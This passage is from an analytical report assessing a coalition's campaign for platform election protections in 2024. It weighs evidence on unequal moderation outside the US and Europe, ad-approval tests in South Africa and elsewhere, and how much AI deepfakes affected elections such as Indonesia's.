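Meta closed its tracking tool CrowdTangle, the opposite of what the coalition wanted. It announced the closure in March 2024 and shut the tool down on 14 August, less than three months before the US election. The Mozilla Foundation and 140 other organisations called the decision "a direct threat" to their ability to protect elections. By then Meta was offering a newer tool, the Meta Content Library, and had given fact-checkers in India early access. But Benavidez and González wrote that researchers needed a university affiliation to use the major platforms' data interfaces and had to say in advance what they intended to publish. Many newsrooms and campaign groups could not meet those terms.

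X published no transparency report in 2022 or 2023, then issued one in September 2024, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights* (2025). X had also reportedly removed years of older transparency reports, according to the same article.

In January 2025 Meta ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also loosened its hate-speech rules on subjects such as immigration and gender. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued that fact-checkers' biases had affected what they chose to check, and that Meta had been removing too much harmless content. He said people should be able to say on Meta's platforms what they could say on television or in Congress. Global Voices reported that YouTube had removed "gender identity" from its hate-speech policy.

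Meta's change exposed a weakness in the coalition's approach. Ask 4 used the protections already tested in the United States as the standard for other countries. A company can therefore narrow the gap between countries by cutting protection in the United States, without doing anything for voters in Africa or Asia.

Country plans did not stop, however. On 22 October 2025, a week before Tanzania voted, TikTok (2025) announced an election centre in Kiswahili.

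Before the US midterms of November 2026, civil society groups again wrote to technology executives, this time about the misuse of AI and confusion over where and how to vote (Verified Voting, *A Call to Tech Companies*, 2026). That October, researchers at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which had signed the ten asks, assessed Facebook, Instagram, X, YouTube, Snapchat and TikTok. *US Election Platform Preparedness 2026* (2026) found that platforms had scaled back fact-checking and trust and safety teams in favour of crowd-sourced and automated systems. The researchers accepted that these systems could work at greater scale but considered them untested as the main safeguard in a fast-moving election.

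The central criticism was that platforms had built AI into their services, from chatbots to moderation, but disclosed little about how it worked or how far it had replaced human oversight. In the United States, researchers had little or no access to these systems, and companies decided whether to grant any. In the EU, the Digital Services Act gave vetted researchers a legal right to data.

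## Were voters outside the United States and Europe less protected?

Voters outside the United States and Europe were probably less protected on some platforms and in some countries, but the evidence is patchier than the campaign suggested. The charge is that companies spent less on the global majority, that moderation worked less well for them, and that their elections suffered as a result. The clearest spending figures cover only Facebook and date from 2021. Tests of moderation exposed serious failures, though some were in the United States and the EU. The claim that elections suffered is the hardest to support, particularly where the Global Coalition for Tech Justice blamed AI.

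Much of the evidence came from coalition members, including Global Witness, the Legal Resources Centre, the African policy group CIPESA and the European Partnership for Democracy.

### Did companies spend less?

Pardal wrote in March 2024 that companies were "barely investing" in preventing harm outside the United States and English-language content. She gave no figures. The companies publish none by country, and the best available numbers come from a leak.

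In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, gave internal company documents to US regulators and Congress. In October of that year, the New York Times reported that one document showed Facebook allocating 87% of its budget for time spent classifying misinformation to the United States and 13% to the rest of the world. North Americans were about 10% of its daily users. On those figures, Facebook budgeted roughly 60 times as much of this work for each North American user as for each user elsewhere. The company replied that the figures were incomplete because they left out its outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked outside the United States. That objection is reasonable, but the fact-checkers would have had to do a great deal of work to close a gap that large. The figures also cover only one kind of work at one company, three years before the 2024 elections.

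Other leaked documents suggest that Facebook neglected some global majority countries more than others. Casey Newton reported in The Verge that the company had sorted countries into tiers for its election work, with Brazil and India in the top tier alongside the United States and most of the world in the bottom tier.

Mozilla (2024) published a wider but less direct measure. Its researcher Odanga Madung reviewed more than 200 election announcements that Meta, TikTok, YouTube and X made between 2016 and 2023, covering 27 countries. Of the 197 measures tied to a particular place, at least 62% applied only to the United States or Europe. Mozilla is not on the coalition's public list of June 2024, but it has worked with Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre.

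Madung counted announcements rather than spending, so a large fact-checking programme and a short media-literacy campaign could each count once. Madung found that few announcements mentioned any sum of money, and that those few did not make clear which measures the money paid for. The United States holds federal elections every two years and Europe contains dozens of countries, so some of the imbalance may reflect how often people there vote. Companies may also announce more where journalists and regulators pay attention.

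Platforms announced digital literacy programmes in 23 of the 27 countries, and fact-checking schemes and changes to moderation policy in 21 each. Madung's findings on the quality of these measures may be more informative than the headline percentage. Meta's announcements for Kenya, Nigeria and Ethiopia were so alike that they seemed to come from a template. Before Brazil's 2022 election, TikTok published a policy that referred to voting by mail, which Brazil does not have. Madung also found that platforms were more likely to act in a global majority country if its election coincided with an American one. If so, 2024, an American election year, should have been one of the better years for voters in those countries.

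The campaign also pointed to cuts in policies and staff. Shtaya told TIME, citing Free Press, that Meta, Twitter and YouTube had together dropped 17 policies against hate speech and disinformation within a year, and that all three had laid off staff. These cuts are evidence that protection got worse, but they affected Americans too, so they do not show that protection became less equal between countries.

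### Did moderation work worse?

The best-known evidence comes from South Africa, where Global Witness and the Legal Resources Centre submitted advertisements that broke the platforms' rules. Global Witness explained that the groups used advertisements because they could schedule them in advance and delete them before anyone saw them.

The first test, in June 2023, used ten xenophobic messages based on real posts. Some called on the police to kill foreigners. The researchers submitted all ten in English and Afrikaans and nine of them in Xhosa and Zulu, for a total of 38 advertisements. According to Global Witness' *Facebook, YouTube and TikTok approve for publication violent xenophobic hate* (2023), the three platforms approved nearly all of them.

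That December the two groups tried again with abuse of the kind that South African women journalists receive. They wrote ten advertisements in each of the same four languages, 40 in all, which called women vermin or prostitutes and urged people to beat or kill them. Global Witness reported these results:

| Platform | Result for the 40 advertisements | Company's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook | Approved all 40 within 24 hours | The ads broke its rules; people and machines make mistakes |
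| TikTok | Approved all 40 within 24 hours | Software flagged the ads, but a human moderator overrode it |
| YouTube | Approved all 40, but limited the audience for 21 | None |
| X | Halted two English ads; left 38 scheduled | None |

The result for X is less certain than the others. Global Witness counted the 38 advertisements as approved, but X does not mark advertisements as approved before they run, and these stayed "scheduled". X halted the other two only after the researchers published harmless test advertisements, which seemed to trigger a review.

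TikTok's reply is awkward for both sides. Global Witness concluded that automated systems could not make up for a lack of human moderators, and the campaign wanted companies to hire more moderators. If TikTok's account is right, its software worked and the human moderator made the mistake. That would point to poor training or supervision, which extra staff alone might not fix. TikTok also said its moderators included speakers of all four languages.

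These tests show that review systems missed flagrant abuse, but not how often. The 40 advertisements contained only ten messages, which the researchers chose because they clearly broke the rules. The researchers also deleted the advertisements early, so later checks never took place; Meta said it could review an advertisement again once it was live. Ordinary posts go through a different process, so a platform might do better or worse with those. Most of the English versions also passed review, so a shortage of Zulu or Xhosa speakers cannot be the whole explanation.

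The Legal Resources Centre later extended its work to the May 2024 election. Jean-Andre Deenik, who described the project for CIPESA, wrote that TikTok and YouTube had accepted advertisements with false voting information, including the wrong election date. Deenik did not say how many there were. The centre also wrote its own "shadow" human rights impact assessment, the kind of study the coalition had asked companies to commission.

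Finding out whether South Africans got worse moderation than Americans or Europeans requires comparing tests across countries. Global Witness has run similar tests elsewhere with election disinformation, such as false voting instructions. The results below come from Global Witness' *TikTok and YouTube pass new test* and *Facebook and TikTok fail to block deceptive ads*, and from a report by Fortune (2024).

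| Election | YouTube | TikTok |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brazil, 2022 | Approved every ad | – |
| United States, 2022 | Rejected every ad | Approved 90% |
| India, 2024 | Approved every ad | Banned in the country |
| Ireland, 2024 (European Parliament) | Caught 14 of 16 | Caught none |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | Rejected the ads | Rejected the ads |
| United States, 2024 | – | Approved four |

YouTube's record fits the coalition's charge well. It blocked false election advertisements in the United States but let a full set through in Brazil at around the same time. It later let a full set through in India too, but caught nearly all the false advertisements in Ireland. These results are the strongest evidence of unequal moderation in any of the tests, although the advertisements differed from country to country.

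TikTok's record does not fit the coalition's belief that companies took more care in the United States and Europe. It failed badly in the United States in 2022 and completely in Ireland in 2024. TikTok told Fortune that the four advertisements it wrongly approved in October 2024 had passed only the first stage of moderation and never ran.

CIPESA's 2024 study of technology and elections in Africa is broader but measures less, relying on interviews with experts and a review of published work and laws. The researchers focused mainly on governments and found that most authoritarian ones had used technology selectively to stay in power. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Using technology during elections* (2024) summarises what platforms are "often accused" of: "minuscule resources" compared with the United States and Europe, too few African moderators and slow responses to reports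 of harm. This is better read as a record of what African specialists believed than as a separate measurement.

### Did Europe's law make a difference?

In October 2025 International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, and the European Partnership for Democracy published a review of the 2024 elections. In it, Calabrese and Müller concluded that the Digital Services Act had forced platforms to take some extra election measures in the EU, and that these had helped keep the situation under control. If they are right, European voters had a legal protection that most others lacked, but their source for the extra measures was a report by Meta.

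The review used cases that held lessons for EU policymakers, drew most often on the United States, Brazil and India, and described its selection as illustrative. It was not designed to compare how well voters were protected.

The European advantage was limited in Romania, where voters got weak protection before the first round of the presidential election despite the Digital Services Act. Influencers promoted the candidate Călin Georgescu in paid TikTok posts. Romanian law required these posts to be labelled as political, but they were not. TikTok did not remove them, although its own rules ban political advertising. In a survey of Romanian users, 73% recalled seeing a lot of content about Georgescu. TikTok disputed research that found its recommendations favoured him.

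### Did AI help decide Indonesia's presidency?

Pardal cited the online hatred that fuelled the genocide against the Rohingya in Myanmar. This was the campaign's most serious example of harm, though it did not concern an election. In 2018 Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. The coalition has weaker evidence for its claims about 2024.

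In its June 2024 appeal to advertisers, the Global Coalition for Tech Justice wrote that AI-generated content had "helped an alleged human rights abuser become president of Indonesia". Prabowo Subianto, who had been a general under the dictator Suharto, won the presidency that February with 58.6% of the vote.

Prabowo's campaign used AI to generate cartoon versions of him as a *gemoy*, or adorable, figure, which helped to distance him from his military past. Heinmaa and Schaible (2025) judged the images very effective in *Safeguarding Democracy*, a study of seven countries for International IDEA. In an exit poll of 2,975 voters, he did best among the young, which analysts of the poll attributed to his "cuddly grandpa" image and his campaign's use of TikTok.

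But the same analysts, in Fulcrum's *Assessing Prabowo-Gibran's Victory*, attributed the win mainly to the popularity of the outgoing president, Joko Widodo, whose approval rating stayed above 75% and whose son was Prabowo's running mate. When Widodo switched his support to Prabowo, his voters followed, and the previous favourite collapsed in the polls. Prabowo needed more than half the vote to avoid a second round. He would have fallen short only if about one in seven of his voters had chosen another candidate, and a cartoon alone is unlikely to have won over that many.

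So "helped" is defensible, but only because it is such a weak word. The example also fits poorly with a complaint about moderation, because a platform that had enforced its rules perfectly in February 2024 might well have left the cartoons up. The campaign made the images to promote its own candidate, and Indonesian law at the time dealt mostly with attacks on opponents. The Constitutional Court has since banned campaigns from using AI to enhance a candidate's image, according to Calabrese and Müller.

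Deceptive deepfakes also spread, and a survey gives some idea of their reach. In *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) interviewed 2,020 voters face to face before the campaign and 1,919 of them again near its end. In the second round, interviewers showed everyone two deepfakes, one of a party leader scolding the candidate Anies Baswedan and one of Prabowo giving a speech in Arabic.

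| Claim | Had already seen or heard it | Believed it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Party leader scolds Anies (deepfake) | 23.2% | 17.6% |
| Prabowo speaks Arabic (deepfake) | 18.6% | 28.2% |
| Nepotism swayed the court ruling that let Widodo's son run (not AI) | 48% | 31% |

Muhtadi and Wihardja called the exposure low, but 23% of an electorate of more than 200 million is over 45 million people. Their better argument for a limited effect is that the more inclined people were to vote for Anies before the campaign, the less likely they were to believe the clip that embarrassed him. That suggests the fakes confirmed opinions more than they changed them. Interviewers asked in both rounds how likely people were to vote for each candidate, but Muhtadi and Wihardja did not report whether seeing a fake had shifted anyone's preference. Far more people had heard the nepotism story, which did not depend on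 AI.

### Pakistan, South Africa and Mexico

The coalition's other three examples were more modest, and none of them claimed that a platform had changed a result.

In Pakistan, it said, a hateful campaign after the election had targeted women journalists and politicians. Heinmaa and Schaible similarly found that false stories about women were a particular problem in Pakistan and Mexico. Such abuse can damage an election without changing who wins, because it drives people out of public life. AI also helped an opposition politician in Pakistan, the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan, who used a clone of his voice to give speeches from prison.

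In South Africa, the coalition said that politicians and other "bad actors" had spread conspiracy theories about vote rigging. Calabrese and Müller similarly describe "cyber troops", people working for parties or the government who used social media to undermine electoral institutions. However, their main source for this dates from 2023, so it does not cover the 2024 vote.

The claim about Mexico was that misinformation had left "some voters" unsure how to mark their ballots. That would be true even if only a handful of people were confused, so it is little evidence of how widespread the problem was. Mexicans also had more help from the platforms than the statement implied. The country's electoral institute worked with WhatsApp on a chatbot that passed suspicious messages, pictures and videos to fact-checkers, and with TikTok on an election guide written for Mexico.

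The coalition published a retrospective on the year, *Clicks, Code, and Consequences*, in April 2025, but this is the campaign's account of its own case and cannot settle these disputes by itself.

### How much did AI matter elsewhere?

Most researchers who looked back on the 2024 elections thought AI had mattered less than people feared. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections* argues that its influence on results had been overestimated. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case of AI use in the year's elections that WIRED magazine had collected. They found that about half were not deceptive, and estimated that people could have made the rest cheaply without AI. The security specialist Bruce Schneier agreed in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*, adding that people often share such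 material to signal which side they are on. However, WIRED could only collect cases that somebody had noticed, and its count does not show how many people saw each one.

One explanation is that using AI openly was safer for creators. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that political consultants, influencers and other creators mostly made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because hidden attacks carried legal and reputational risks. Prabowo's cartoons fit that description.

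The findings for poorer countries were similar. Heinmaa and Schaible studied Bangladesh, Ghana, Indonesia, Mexico, Mongolia, Pakistan and South Africa. They found organised attempts to manipulate online debate in all seven, but concluded that generative AI had not yet had a serious impact on election campaigning. In Bangladesh, an analysis they cite found that AI had produced only 1.9% of misleading content. The ruling party there had more success with the older method of promoting "experts" who did not exist, whom real news organisations then quoted. These findings support the coalition's general complaint about disinformation more than its emphasis on AI.

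Meta reached a similar conclusion about its own services in December 2024, when its president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, reviewed the year in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* (2024). Clegg told reporters that there had been little AI-generated misinformation and that Meta had quickly labelled or removed it, according to Interaksyon's *Meta says gen AI had muted impact on global elections this year* (2024). Meta said that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers had rated, and that it had taken down about 20 covert influence operations, according to Silicon Republic's *Meta claims AI content made up less than 1pc of election misinformation*.

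The 1% figure is least informative about the countries that most worried the coalition. It covers only what fact-checkers examined, so a fake in a language few of them read would probably not be counted. It also could not include private WhatsApp messages, which Meta cannot read. Yet in case studies for Mozilla, Divij Joshi described how Indian parties had used WhatsApp groups to target voters in 2019, and Lorena Regattieri and Débora Salles described the app's role in spreading disinformation around Brazil's 2022 election.

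All of this evidence is about the technology of 2024, and it has aged quickly. By April 2026, The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) described a very different campaign season in the United States. Most of the state laws it discusses require political actors to disclose their use of AI but do not limit it. Tim Harper of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital rights group, wanted platforms to renew the election commitments they had made in 2024.
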